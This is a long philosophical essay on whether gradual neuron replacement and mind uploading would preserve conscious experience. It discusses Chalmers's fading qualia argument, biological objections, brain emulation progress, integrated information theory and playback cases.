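This is a fair reply to Chalmers's point that small causes with large effects always allow for moderate effects too. In this model, vividness never settles between 0.71 and zero. Chalmers also worries that someone could make experience blink on and off by swapping a single neuron. In the model, zero is also a stable level when *L* is between –1/4 and 0, so putting the last neuron back would not restore the lost experience.

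Mogensen objects that Sebastián and Martínez give no positive reason to think that experience obeys an equation like this. He also points out that *H* still falls continuously, and that the model doesn't specify how quickly.

The equation supports him on both points. If *L* is slightly below –1/4, vividness stays near 0.71 for a while before it collapses. At one ten-thousandth below, it takes about 300 units of time to pass that region, and at one millionth below, about 3,000. A unit could be a millisecond or a month. During the collapse, the person passes through every faded level while still reporting bright red. If they started from a level of 1, they had also lost almost 30 percent of their vividness before the collapse began. Chalmers could say that this person is in the same position as Joe. A different equation might keep vividness steadier before the collapse, but it would need supporting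 evidence.

Research on living brains doesn't seem to provide that support. In *A dynamic bifurcation mechanism explains cortex-wide neural correlates of conscious access*, Klatzmann, Froudist-Walsh and colleagues (2025) also invoke a bifurcation, a sudden change in a system's stable states. But their bifurcation changes how neurons fire, and perfect chips would go through the same change at the same moment. Sebastián and Martínez need experience to collapse while the firing pattern stays the same, which no recording of brain activity could show.

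### Less experience of the same kind

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) suggests another way Joe's experience could diminish without his being wrong about it. Joe could have the same vivid experience as before but a smaller amount of it.

The idea of an amount of experience comes from a thought experiment about duplicated brains. Bostrom argues that making an exact copy of a brain in severe pain doubles the amount of pain, even though neither brain feels worse pain than the original did. Otherwise, making the copy would not be wrong as far as suffering is concerned.

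Bostrom then argues that the amount of experience can be a fraction. He assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious, and imagines building it from parts that sometimes give the wrong output. On one lucky run, every part happens to give the right output, so the computer goes through exactly the same states as a reliable one. If the parts are nearly reliable, it presumably has the experience. If their outputs are completely random, it isn't running the program and has no experience. Bostrom finds it implausible that experience switches off at an exact level of reliability. He also argues that it can't switch off piece by piece, because all the parts are equally unreliable. He concludes that the amount of experience shrinks smoothly, and that a computer might have, for example, 0.85 of a mind.

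If Joe's experience diminished in this way, he would be right to say that he saw bright red. If his headache went from 1 unit to 0.3, it would feel just as bad to him, but there would be less pain in the world, just as there is less when one person has a headache than when two people do. In Mogensen's account, it is indeterminate in the middle of the series whether there is any pain, rather than there being a smaller amount of it.

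*The Gradability of ‘Conscious’* (2026) gives some linguistic support to the idea that consciousness can come in amounts. It argues that "conscious" sometimes works as a "minimal-standard" adjective, like "wet". One towel can be wetter than another, but any amount of water makes a towel wet. If "conscious" works the same way, Joe is plainly conscious as long as he has any experience left. This fits Bostrom's account better than Mogensen's, although how people use a word can't settle what happens in Joe's brain.

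Mogensen objects that Bostrom doesn't explain how the series ends. If reducing the amount of an experience always preserves its quality, Robot has the experience too. If the quality lasts until the final replacement and then disappears, that is a case of suddenly disappearing qualia. But Bostrom seems to have an answer. If the amount shrinks in equal steps over a hundred billion replacements, the last one removes only a hundred-billionth of the original amount. The amount then reaches zero as smoothly as the length of a burning candle does, without a break in the laws of nature.

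A more serious problem is that Bostrom gives no reason to expect the amount of experience to shrink when the chips are perfect. In his example, it shrinks because the parts are unreliable, but Joe's chips are as reliable as the neurons they replaced. A biological theorist would have to add that the amount depends on how much living tissue there is. Bostrom says only that his proposal undermines one argument for organizational invariance, and that the principle might be plausible on other grounds.

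## Whether an artificial part could do everything a neuron does

In the cases so far, the engineers have had perfect chips. Block doubts that anyone could make them but sets the doubt aside for the sake of argument, and Mogensen does the same. If no artificial part can do everything a neuron does, there is no series of duplicates leading from the person to Robot, and no perfect upload.

This is not a problem for Chalmers, because organizational invariance applies only to systems that have the same organization as a conscious person. As Mogensen points out, the principle could be true even if the laws of nature allowed only neurons, glia and the like to have that organization. Chalmers also considers the practical obstacle that a chip might not fit into the space a neuron occupies. He doesn't see why a lack of room should affect the principle. Gradual replacement must be possible between some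 pairs of systems, and it would be arbitrary if the principle held only for those pairs.

Someone deciding whether to upload also needs the "if" part of the principle to be true of her own upload. Suppose she is 90 percent confident in the principle and 50 percent confident that her upload would match her brain closely enough. She is then 45 percent confident that she would keep her experience, plus whatever chance she gives to a poorly matched upload being conscious anyway. Better philosophical arguments for the principle could raise the 45 percent to 50 at most, and any further increase would have to come from neuroscience and engineering.

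### Two reasons for wanting living tissue

Biological theorists can accept Chalmers's principle and still doubt that silicon could have a brain's organization. In *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness*, for example, Godfrey-Smith (2026) denies that two systems could do exactly the same things, internally and externally, but differ in whether they are conscious. He claims that a brain does different things from a computer, no matter how the computer is programmed.

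In *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2026), Block takes seriously the view that does conflict with the principle, that biological tissue matters to consciousness even when silicon does the same job. According to *Does consciousness require biology?*, a summary of the paper on the blog SelfAwarePatterns, he distinguishes the brain's computations from the "subcomputational" biological mechanisms that carry them out, and argues that theorists have neglected the possibility that consciousness requires those mechanisms.

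Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, makes a slightly different distinction between two views and objects to both. Some biological theorists think that ordinary computers could never match a conscious animal's broad abilities. Schwitzgebel considers this a risky prediction, because frogs are probably near the low end of conscious animals, and these theorists must therefore hold that no ordinary computer will ever do what a frog does. Others think a computer could match those abilities and still lack some low-level process that experience requires. Schwitzgebel replies that experience would then seem to play no important psychological role, and he again appeals to the many materials that alien minds are probably made of.

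He suggests reading Godfrey-Smith as someone who doubts that computers could match the broad abilities, but that doesn't seem quite right. In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016), Godfrey-Smith accepts that a robot could really learn and perceive, in a coarse sense of those words. He thinks the robot would lack a lot of finer activity, and he suspects that this activity matters much more to feeling than to intelligence. So Godfrey-Smith too needs to explain why it matters to feeling.

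### What neurons do besides fire

In the simplest picture of the brain, a neuron adds up its inputs and either fires or doesn't. A chip could easily do that. The case against duplicate neurons is that this picture leaves out most of what a neuron does.

Godfrey-Smith starts with metabolism, the chemistry that keeps a cell alive. It happens in water, on a scale of nanometres, where water molecules hit each larger molecule trillions of times a second. The cell works by nudging this random motion in useful directions, rather than through parts that work like gears. In a neuron, metabolism is mixed up with signalling, so responding to one signal changes how the neuron will respond to the next. Computer engineers try to prevent such changes, so that a chip behaves the same way after its billionth operation as after its first.

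Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, gives reasons from neuroscience to doubt that an artificial part could do everything a neuron does. Neurons affect each other partly through substances such as nitric oxide, which spreads through tissue without passing through a synapse. Astrocytes, a type of glial cell, regulate synapses and directly control some behaviour in fruit flies, including the startle response. Cao also questions whether the neuron is the right unit to replace. A single dendrite, one of a neuron's input branches, can produce local electrical spikes and release transmitter without much effect on the rest of the cell, so a chip that copied only the neuron's main output would not reproduce this activity.

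Chalmers can add all of it to the engineers' list. His chips already have devices for sensing and releasing chemicals, and he lets the engineers replace glia. A chip doesn't need a molecular storm inside it if it responds as the neuron would have.

Cao doubts that an artificial part could do everything a neuron does. Simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computing. She argues that if the simulation is enough orders of magnitude less efficient than the real interaction, the laws of nature may rule it out in the time and space available. Block similarly doubts that a device could simulate some of these mechanisms in real time and in a small space. This is a good objection to a chip that tracks every molecule. But a chip might need only a few summary quantities if the neuron's responses depend only on those, just as a weather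 forecaster doesn't need to track every molecule of air.

Cao's argument also does not count against Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance, and she says the two are compatible. She says she is agnostic or even optimistic about copying very specific abilities under restricted conditions, but she has doubts about copying everything a brain does at once.

The chemistry also makes some stages of replacement harder than others. Only the chips that border living tissue have to detect and release real chemicals, and keep a supply of them. A half-silicon brain might therefore be harder to build than an all-silicon one. This is a problem for gradual uploading, which has to pass through the half-silicon stage in a living person.

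### Brain rhythms

In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) notes that besides the firing of individual neurons, a brain has slower rhythms that span large areas and belong to no single neuron. Ions moving back and forth across the membranes of huge numbers of cells produce these rhythms, which electrodes on the scalp can detect. The rhythms and the firing influence each other but are partly distinct. Godfrey-Smith conjectures that experience depends on the combination.

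His evidence is that the rhythms change with sleep, anaesthesia and attention, even in animals as distant from us as flies. In an experiment by Martyna Grabowska and colleagues, flies saw a large object and a small one, flickering at different rates. Flies usually attend to the larger object, and the researchers could tell which one a fly was attending to by which flicker rate appeared in its brain activity. They then activated a reward circuit in the fly's brain to make the small object more attractive. The fly attended to it more, and a faster rhythm in its brain, at 20 to 30 cycles a second, synchronised with the small object's flicker.

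The researchers changed the reward, not the rhythm, so the rhythm could still be a by-product, like the hum of an old computer. Godfrey-Smith is more convinced by evidence that people do better at memory tasks when a device on the scalp brings a slow rhythm into closer synchrony, though this is evidence about memory rather than experience. Block raised another difficulty, asking him why flickering electric lights don't have obvious effects on experience if the rhythms matter so much to it. Godfrey-Smith calls this a good question.

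If the rhythms affect firing, contributing to them is part of what a neuron does, and a chip that doesn't contribute isn't a duplicate. That makes the chip harder to build but doesn't undermine the principle. If the rhythms don't affect firing, chips could leave them out without changing anything the person says or judges. Anyone who thinks experience would fade as a result then faces the same problem as in Joe's case, where a person's experience fades but he still judges that it hasn't.

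Godfrey-Smith thinks they do affect firing, and that a computer calculating a rhythm doesn't itself have one. The right hardware would need something like cell membranes, arranged so that the size and shape of the parts affected the rhythm, but he doesn't think it would have to be alive. His view therefore rules out human experience in present computers, but not in artificial brains in general.

He also thinks the rhythms would help explain what experience is like. At any moment your experience includes your mood, background noise and the feel of your body, as well as whatever has your attention. A brain-wide rhythm that many influences modify at once seems to have a similar structure. The resemblance is suggestive, but many influences can also modify the state of an ordinary network of chips at once.

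Block's preferred candidate is the way nervous systems convert electrical signals into chemical ones and back. Godfrey-Smith thinks a large, fast brain that learns probably needs both kinds of signal, because chemical signals that spread everywhere are slow and a purely electrical network might be hard to rewire through experience. That would explain why brains work this way, but he doesn't yet see how it helps to explain conscious experience.

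Seth ties consciousness to life but doesn't require life to be carbon-based. He lists features of brains that a digital computer can only approximate, including continuous electromagnetic fields, the fine timing of events and the free diffusion of transmitters. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, replies that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems. A radio, for instance, has continuous fields. Seth's list therefore gives more reason to doubt that a digital program could do everything a neuron does than to doubt that any non-living part could.

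Saad, in *In Search of A Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, argues that most proposed links between biology and consciousness wouldn't decide whether AI could be conscious. The claim that would decide it is that consciousness requires biological states, at least under the laws of nature. The evidence about rhythms and transmitters identifies features that a cautious engineer would want to copy, but it doesn't come close to establishing that claim.

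### How fine is fine enough

Chalmers requires a duplicate to match the original in enough functional detail to determine everything the original is disposed to do. Godfrey-Smith objects that behaviour can also be described in more or less detail. For example, a person might answer a question a millisecond later or raise an arm a millimetre higher. No chip will ever be a perfect duplicate if these count as differences, so anyone who excludes them must say which differences do count. He concludes that functional similarity is a matter of degree, and that it makes no sense to ask how exact a "perfect" duplicate's timing must be.

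*From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* offers a way to make the question answerable by defining a duplicate relative to a scientific model. A duplicate must have the measurable properties and causal processes that the model describes, while a simulation only needs states that map onto the model's mathematics. Whether an artificial heart is a duplicate therefore depends on the model. A pump can duplicate the heart in a model of blood flow, but not in a model that includes the hormone the heart releases to help control blood pressure.

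Doctors can find out whether the hormone matters for a heart by watching the patient, but nobody knows which model of a neuron would preserve experience. A coarse model might reproduce all the behaviour a friend or doctor would notice, yet leave out something that experience depends on. A model that included every ion would avoid this risk, but no engineer could build a part to match it.

Matching behaviour alone is too coarse a standard. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It might write just like the diarist, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make one up. They call such a model a simulation, whereas an emulation produces the same outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. Their definition leaves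 that level open, and they say that researchers don't yet know which biological details a faithful emulation needs.

In *The Conscious Mind*, and again after Godfrey-Smith's 2023 talk, Chalmers replied to the demand for perfection by pointing out that brains are noisy. If the same neuron received the same input again, it might fire slightly earlier or later. A chip only has to stay within that range of variation, because then it does only what the neuron itself might have done.

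Godfrey-Smith answers that small differences build up over time, and simple arithmetic shows when he is right. Suppose that each neuron's timing varies randomly by about 1 millisecond, and that each chip has the same random variation but is also 0.1 milliseconds late on average. When a signal passes through *n* neurons or chips in turn, the random errors partly cancel, so the total variation grows with the square root of *n*, while the chips' average delay grows in proportion to *n*.

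| Cells the signal has passed through | Random variation | Accumulated lateness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 ms | 0.1 ms |
| 100 | 10 ms | 10 ms |
| 10,000 | 100 ms | 1,000 ms |

A chip can stay within a neuron's normal range and still be a bad replacement if it always errs in the same direction. If every chip is slightly late, for example, the delay is undetectable in one chip but obvious in a long chain of them. Engineers could measure and correct a constant delay, but errors in learning would be harder to fix. If chips strengthened their connections slightly too readily, each error would affect what the brain learned next, and after some years the upload might have noticeably different habits from the ones the person would otherwise have had.

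### Duplicates that are only close

Every real upload would be an approximate duplicate at best. Strictly, organizational invariance says nothing about it.

But an exact match can't be necessary for keeping one's experience. Neurons die, and learning changes the connections between them, yet people go on having much the same experiences. An upload needs to differ from the original brain, in the respects that matter, by no more than a brain can safely differ from itself over time. Since nobody knows which respects matter, this comparison is reassuring only for kinds of change that living brains go through, and no living brain has kept working after losing its ion flows.

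Godfrey-Smith thinks that giving up exact duplication also defeats the fading argument. As the chips go in, he says, the person works and behaves more and more differently, so we need not think that their experience stays the same. But small differences don't seem to be enough. Suppose Joe has slightly inaccurate chips and speaks a few milliseconds late. If he still tells his friends that the uniforms are bright red while really seeing pale pink, he is just as wrong as he would be without the delay, and his mistake is just as hard to believe. The differences would defeat the argument only if they changed his judgments, so that he said the uniforms looked dull. But then doctors could hear about the problem and do something about it.

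Approximation does help the critic in another way. When Block objected that something must be the matter with Joe, Chalmers could answer that Joe's organization was identical to a healthy person's. But an approximate Joe has known defects, and a critic can suggest that one of them has damaged his introspection, much as a stroke can leave a patient unable to recognize their own blindness. The defender then has to argue that the defects are too small or in the wrong place to do that. This may well be true of good chips, but showing it requires evidence about the chips.

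### Artificial neurons and working implants

*Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), by David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London, provides some evidence about how hard it is to imitate a single neuron. They trained artificial networks to predict, to the nearest millisecond, when a neuron from a rat's cortex would fire, and needed a network five to eight layers deep. Most of the difficulty came from one type of receptor, the NMDA receptor. Without it, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

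*The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler and colleagues, 2024) matched the same data with fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers, where the earlier network had used millions. It did so by giving its artificial neuron slowly fading memories, as a real neuron has. This weakens a common reading of the earlier result, that one neuron is as complex as a whole deep network, and supports the idea that summary quantities would be enough for a chip. But both teams imitated a detailed computer model of a neuron rather than a living cell, and they imitated only its electrical responses, so they did not test the roles of nitric oxide, astrocytes or learning.

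Researchers have also made progress with physical devices. Santora (2020), in *Artificial neurons may repair damaged cells and circuits*, describes a silicon chip that functions much like a live neuron, though at a quarter the size of a postage stamp it is vastly bigger than one. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* cites a device that Keene and colleagues connected to living cells in 2020. The cells released dopamine, which changed the strength of the connection, as it can in a real synapse. In 2000, Attila Szücs and colleagues carried out something like the first step of Chalmers's series by wiring an electronic neuron into the small circuit that drives part of a lobster's stomach. The living neurons had lost their normal rhythm, and the mixed circuit regained it.

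Today's implants mostly replace senses. More than a million people have received cochlear implants, in which about 20 electrodes replace some 3,500 sensory cells in the inner ear. A retinal chip called PRIMA has 378 light-sensitive pixels. In a trial of the chip published in 2025, 26 of the 32 people examined after a year could see meaningfully better. These replacements are coarse enough for users to notice. Speech through a cochlear implant often sounds robotic at first, and users get better at understanding it as their brains adapt.

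Implants for hearing and sight send signals into a living brain, so a biological theorist can say that the brain produces the experience. An implant in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, comes closer to doing the work of neurons. Robert Hampson and colleagues (2018) recorded activity in one part of the hippocampus, calculated how the next part should respond, and stimulated it with that pattern. Patients' memory improved by roughly a third. But the device assisted living tissue that was still in place. No surgeon has yet replaced a piece of someone's cortex with an artificial part that does the same job.

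### How far brain emulation has come

An emulation needs a map of the brain's wiring, a record of what its neurons do, and a model that combines the two. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, all three improved a great deal between 2008 and 2025. Researchers have mapped the complete wiring of several adult fruit fly brains. The cost of mapping one neuron fell from about $16,500 in the original roundworm project to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. In living mice, researchers can record from about a million cortical neurons, but the method is too slow to detect every spike.

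Nobody has recorded every spike from at least 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain, even a worm's. Models of the fly brain reproduce the known behaviour of some circuits, and models of the roundworm reproduce some of its movements. Simulations on large computer clusters have approached the size of a human brain, but they use simplified neurons and no data from any particular person on how those neurons should behave.

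According to the summary of findings from the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, researchers might faithfully capture brains with fewer than a million neurons, such as those of flies and bees, within the decade for a few hundred million dollars. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, and a human has about a million times as many as a fly. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that mapping a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for checking the results by hand. That is between $100 and $300 per neuron. At $100 each, mapping the hundred billion neurons of one human brain would cost $10 trillion. Better software for tracing neurons could reduce this a lot, since most of the cost is human checking. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says human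 brain emulation will happen, but puts it a few decades away.

More funding for brain mapping won't by itself show how neurons function. Existing maps mostly show which neurons connect, and include little information about which receptors and channels each one has. Researchers can't yet work out what a neuron does from its shape and connections, and for large brains they won't be able to record from every cell in the foreseeable future. Uploading someone by slicing and scanning their brain would therefore require guessing how billions of their neurons had behaved. Most current models also leave out neuromodulators, chemicals that adjust the activity of whole groups of neurons and feature heavily in the biological case against chips.

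Zanichelli and colleagues recommend emulating small animals in great detail first, to find out which details matter. Once researchers had a fly emulation that behaved like the real fly, they could remove its astrocytes and see whether it still startled. Experiments like this could settle how detailed a match has to be to preserve a fly's behaviour. They couldn't show directly whether the same match would preserve the fly's experience, if it has any. For that, an uploader would still rely on the argument about Joe.

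## From chips in the skull to software on a computer

In Chalmers's thought experiment, a separate chip replaces each neuron. An upload's neurons would probably be entries in a computer's memory instead, and a much smaller number of processors would update them in turn. Someone could accept that a brain made of a hundred billion separate chips would be conscious and still doubt that a program would be.

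### One worker doing everyone's job

Chalmers gets from chips in the skull to software on a computer with a story about tiny workers who replace the neurons. Workers then take over each other's jobs until one worker does everything, using records on paper. Chalmers calls this last worker "a sort of causal facilitator". A computer's processor plays the same role, with memory in place of paper.

The fading argument seems to apply to this second series too. The series starts with Robot, whose brain has one chip per neuron. Two of the chips then come to share a processor, then three, and so on, until after about a hundred billion mergers a single processor runs everything. Robot says and judges the same things at every stage, so if experience fades along the way, someone in the series is in Joe's position. Unlike in the first series, a change of material can't explain the fading, because every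 stage is silicon.

The engineers could start merging the chips while half the brain is still alive, as long as the processor is fast enough. Suppose each simulated neuron needs 1,000 operations every millisecond. A processor that performs a billion operations a second could simulate 1,000 neurons and still send signals to their living neighbours on time. A worker doing the calculations with a pencil would be too slow, so Chalmers also needs his claim that speed makes no difference to experience to cover that case.

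*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) gives a small example that helps show whether the causal structure survives this sharing. A system has two parts, *x* and *y*, which are each 0 or 1. At every step, *x* takes the previous value of *y*, and *y* takes the previous value of *x*, flipped if an input signal arrives. Suppose *x* is 0, *y* is 1 and there is no input. Two separate devices would change together, giving *x* = 1 and *y* = 0. A single processor that overwrites *x* and then uses the new *x* to compute *y* would wrongly get *y* = 1.

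The processor therefore has to keep the old values until it finishes the round. Each record then depends on the previous round's records just as each device depended on the other. If we changed a record by hand, later records would change as the devices would have. Chalmers's definition of organization requires only this, so by his definition the organization is preserved when the devices share a processor, at least if we look only at complete rounds.

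But neurons that used to affect each other directly now do so only through the processor, and if it breaks down, they all stop. Living neurons also stop together when the blood supply fails, and nobody treats the heart as part of the organization of thought. The comparison is imperfect, because the processor carries each neuron's signals to the next one and blood doesn't.

Chalmers gives a general argument that software is enough for experience. A simulated rainstorm isn't wet, but a simulated computer is a computer, because being a computer depends only on organization. If experience also depends only on organization, a good enough simulation will have it. This shows that a simulation can sometimes be the real thing, but not that experience is more like computing than like wetness. Kanai and Ma conclude that anyone who denies consciousness to a brain simulation should say which structure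 it lacks, and defenders of integrated information theory have an answer.

### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed integrated information theory (IIT). It starts from features that every experience seems to have, such as being a unified whole, and derives requirements for the physical system that has the experience. The main requirement is that the system's parts affect one another in a way that doesn't reduce to what the parts do separately.

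Imagine two lamps, each of which copies the other's last state. If we cut the wires between them, we can no longer predict what either will do, so the pair has some causal power as a whole. If each lamp instead keeps its own state, cutting the wires makes no difference, and the pair has none. IIT generalizes this test by scoring a system on how much it loses from the cut that does the least damage. Overlapping sets of parts can't all have experiences, so only the set with the highest score counts, at whatever level of detail gives that score. Such a set is called a *complex*. A second quantity, Φ (phi), measures how much experience a complex has by adding up all the cause-and-effect structure within it.

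In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) applied the theory to a 117-unit computer they designed to simulate a system of four on-off units. As Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, the computer stores the current state of the four units, combines it with a stored description of how they behave, and holds the result in a buffer until a clock lets it replace the old state. The computer needs eight updates for each step of the original system, but its simulated states follow the same sequence.

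The four units form a single complex with a Φ of about 391. The computer as a whole has zero integration and breaks up into 24 small complexes, each with a Φ of 6 or less. When the researchers had the computer simulate a different four-unit system, its causal structure hardly changed, even though the two four-unit systems have very different causal structures. They also treated larger groups of the computer's parts as single units and still didn't find the original system's structure. They think the same would be true of a bigger computer of this type, because it would still route everything through a few central parts.

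A defender of Chalmers could object that this computer is not a functional duplicate in his sense. *From cacophony to hierarchy* points out that it produces the same outputs as the four units by a different algorithm. An emulation that computed each neuron's next state from that neuron's own inputs would be a closer match, but what IIT implies about a computer doesn't depend on the program it runs. In *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch (2014) consider a computer that simulates a brain down to the biophysics of its synapses. They expect it to break up into many tiny complexes as well, because each transistor interacts directly with only a few others. They compare experience to mass, since simulating a giant star doesn't bend the space around the computer.

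IIT does not require a conscious system to be biological, though. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's would be conscious as we are. So someone who accepts IIT might agree with Chalmers about chips in the skull and disagree with him about software. Even the chips might not preserve consciousness if each were a small conventional computer, because in IIT a group of parts counts as one unit of a larger complex only if the group is itself integrated.

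The evidence for the theory comes from human brains. Doctors can stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse and measure how complex the response is. Marshall and colleagues report that an IIT-inspired measure of this complexity reliably separates conscious from unconscious people in sleep, under anaesthesia and after brain injury. This supports the idea that integration matters, but it can't show whether the integration has to be in the hardware, because in a living brain the physical interactions and the computation change together.

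Kanai and Ma also question the choice of units. IIT's defenders analyse a computer as a collection of hardware elements, but those may not be the natural parts of the system running on it. Kanai and Ma also doubt the rule that only one level of detail can have experience. Without that rule, a simulation could be conscious at its own, coarser level even if its transistors formed tiny complexes too. The calculations with larger units don't settle this disagreement, since they use IIT's own rules about which groups count.

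Another criticism comes from *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020), which describes two circuits that could operate the same tollbooth. One has feedback and a Φ above zero, while the other has neither. The difference comes from how the designer encoded the circuit's eight internal states as 0s and 1s. It seems odd for consciousness to depend on such a choice. A defender of IIT can reply that a different encoding requires different wiring, and that the theory is about the wiring.

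### Moving Tononi's brain out of his head

The replacement arguments also challenge IIT. In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, Shanahan (2015) imagines using nanotransfer to move Tononi's neurons one by one to a computer outside his head, without his knowledge. Once two connected neurons have both moved, their connection becomes software too. By the end, no biological neuron is doing anything, and "Twin Tononi" exists only as a program but still gives lectures on why programs can't be conscious.

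Shanahan thinks IIT implies that experience gradually fades during the transfer, but it might also change suddenly. Tononi and Koch imagine slowly weakening the 200 million nerve fibres that join the two halves of the brain. Suppose the whole brain starts with a score of 10 and each half would score 4 alone. The whole brain's score falls smoothly, but once it drops below 4, the halves become the highest-scoring sets and one mind becomes two. The same could happen to what is left of Tononi's living brain.

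A sudden change of this kind avoids some of Chalmers's criticism. He objected that any threshold would be arbitrary, but the formula determines this one, and all the underlying quantities change smoothly. However, nobody has calculated where the threshold would fall in a brain, and the strength of this reply depends on whether the formula is right.

The intermediate stages would still include people like Joe. Tononi and Koch say that the retina, and circuits that leave the main complex and return to it, can influence experience without being part of what has it. If Tononi's visual cortex moved to the computer, it would presumably become like the retina. He would lose at least part of his visual experience but go on describing the colours in front of him. IIT's defenders must therefore accept that a rational person could be so badly wrong about their own experience. They can't easily use Mogensen's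 reply that the middle cases are vague, because IIT assigns every set of parts an exact score.

Shanahan then offers Tononi $10,000 to be switched to the digital version, tortured, made to forget the torture and switched back. If IIT is true, nobody suffers and Tononi remembers nothing, so he should accept. Shanahan suspects that no supporter of the theory would. He is probably right, but their refusal would be little evidence against the theory. A person who was 95 percent sure of IIT could reasonably refuse to take a 5 percent chance of being tortured for $10,000.

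He has a better argument about self-knowledge. Tononi says he is certain that he is conscious, but his high Φ doesn't make him say so, since his low-Φ twin says the same for the same functional reasons. It is then hard to see why only Tononi would be justified. A defender can reply, as a biological theorist can, that Tononi has the experience itself as evidence and his twin doesn't.

### Playing back a recording

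Suppose engineers log every signal that the chips in Robot's head send during a basketball game. Later they reset Robot, show it exactly the same game and begin replacing the chips with playback devices. Each device sends the logged signals at the logged times, regardless of the signals it receives. Robot cheers and complains about its headache just as before, even when no chips remain. The question is whether its experience, if it had any, has stopped.

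On Chalmers's account, the playback is not a duplicate because, like Block's bucket of water, the devices wouldn't respond correctly to other inputs. So organizational invariance gives no reason to think that a recording is conscious, although it doesn't rule that out.

The computer scientist Mark Bishop thinks this appeal to what would have happened is illegitimate. In *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002), he argues that over a limited period, every open physical system goes through the sequence of states in a given run of a program. If going through the sequence were enough for experience, even a rock would have every sort of experience. Defenders of computation rely on the requirement about other inputs to avoid this conclusion. *Counterfactuals, Computation, and Consciousness* summarizes Bishop as responding that a lack of such unrealized possibilities can affect consciousness only if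 we abandon physicalism. He thinks that if two systems do physically the same things during the game, what they didn't do can't make one conscious and the other not.

The obvious answer is that the chips and the playback devices work differently in the actual game. A chip sends its signal because of the signals that reached it, while a playback device sends it because of the log.

This answer doesn't cover a harder case, in which each playback device has a working chip as a backup that takes over only if the inputs differ from the log. The combination would respond correctly to any input, so it seems to meet Chalmers's definition. But the backups do nothing throughout the game, and since unplugging them wouldn't change a single signal, it would be strange if doing so ended an experience. In 1989 the philosopher Tim Maudlin described a machine with idle parts of this kind, which he called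 Olympia.

Kanai and Ma deal with Olympia by tightening the definition so that the part that would respond differently must also be the part producing the system's activity now. A working chip passes this test, and a playback device fails it whether or not it has a backup. This requirement seems right, but their account has trouble with ordinary software. They say that a circuit with a new component for every step doesn't have the same structure as the two-part system above, because no single component plays the part of *y* throughout. A program that wrote each new value to a new place in memory would be much like that circuit, yet presumably nobody's experience depends on whether a programmer chose to overwrite old values. Kanai and Ma allow units that don't correspond to single pieces of hardware, which might help, but they would have to explain why allowing such units doesn't also give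 the circuit the same structure as the two-part system.

The fading argument is also uncomfortable for Chalmers here. If Robot's experience has partly faded when half its chips are playback devices, Robot is as wrong about its experience as Joe is. Chalmers can say that this Robot is faulty, since its visual system would have kept signalling red even if a uniform had turned green. But no uniform does turn green, and every signal in Robot's head matches those in a healthy system. He would have to accept that a fault that never shows can cut someone off from their own experience, which is close to what Block says about Joe.

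People who reject functionalism face the problem too. Tononi and Koch hold that a silent neuron contributes to experience as long as it could have fired, and stops contributing if a drug disables it. Nobody could report the difference, because the neuron sends no signals either way. There may also be an independent reason to think that such unrealized possibilities affect experience. *Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness*, an abstract for a talk that responds to Bishop, suggests that experience involves expectations about what you would sense if you moved. Having an expectation means being disposed to enter a certain state, even if you never move. Seeing a cup as solid might therefore depend partly on what your brain would do if you walked around it.

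An upload that responds to its surroundings avoids most of these difficulties because it isn't a recording. Programs that store a result and reuse it when the same input returns are probably harmless, since the output still depends on the input. But a technician who replays a log of an upload's worst day to find a fault would have reason to care whether the replay produces experience.

### Computation that dies with its hardware

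The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton introduced the term "mortal computation" for computing in which the program is lost when the particular machine that runs it stops working. Unlike an ordinary program, which works equally well on any suitable computer, a mortal program comes to depend, through learning, on the quirks of its own machine's components, so it would fail on a machine with different quirks. Brains seem to be like this, because the strength of a connection between two neurons is useful only in combination with how those two cells happen to behave.

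For an uploader, this is mostly a problem about copying. A scan that recorded the connections but assumed average neurons would produce a mind that didn't work properly. Copying could work if engineers could measure and record all the neurons' quirks as well. Mortality in this sense doesn't imply that a successful copy would be unconscious.

A stronger view is that a conscious system has to keep itself going. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) rejects computational functionalism on thermodynamic grounds. It holds that a system has causal power of its own only if its material sustains that power against the constant tendency of energy and order to dissipate. In a digital computer, the power supply and error correction do this for the program, and the paper agrees with IIT that an exact simulation of a brain would score about zero. An uploader might wonder why it matters what does the sustaining. A patient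 on a ventilator needs a machine to stay alive and is no less conscious for it, though her cells still do most of the work of keeping her alive.

Mortal hardware would also affect which routes to uploading could work. Nobody could load a scan onto it, because it can't accept a copied program. Nanotransfer might still work, since a device could learn to imitate a neuron despite its own quirks. But the resulting upload would have no backups and couldn't move to a faster machine, so it would lack much of what makes uploading attractive.

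### Hardware that would leave the least doubt

The disagreements above lead to different verdicts on different machines.

| What runs the upload | If organization is enough | If IIT is right | If living tissue is necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate device for each neuron, wired like the brain | Conscious | Possibly conscious | Not conscious |
| A conventional computer that simulates each neuron in turn | Conscious | Tiny fragments of experience at most | Not conscious |
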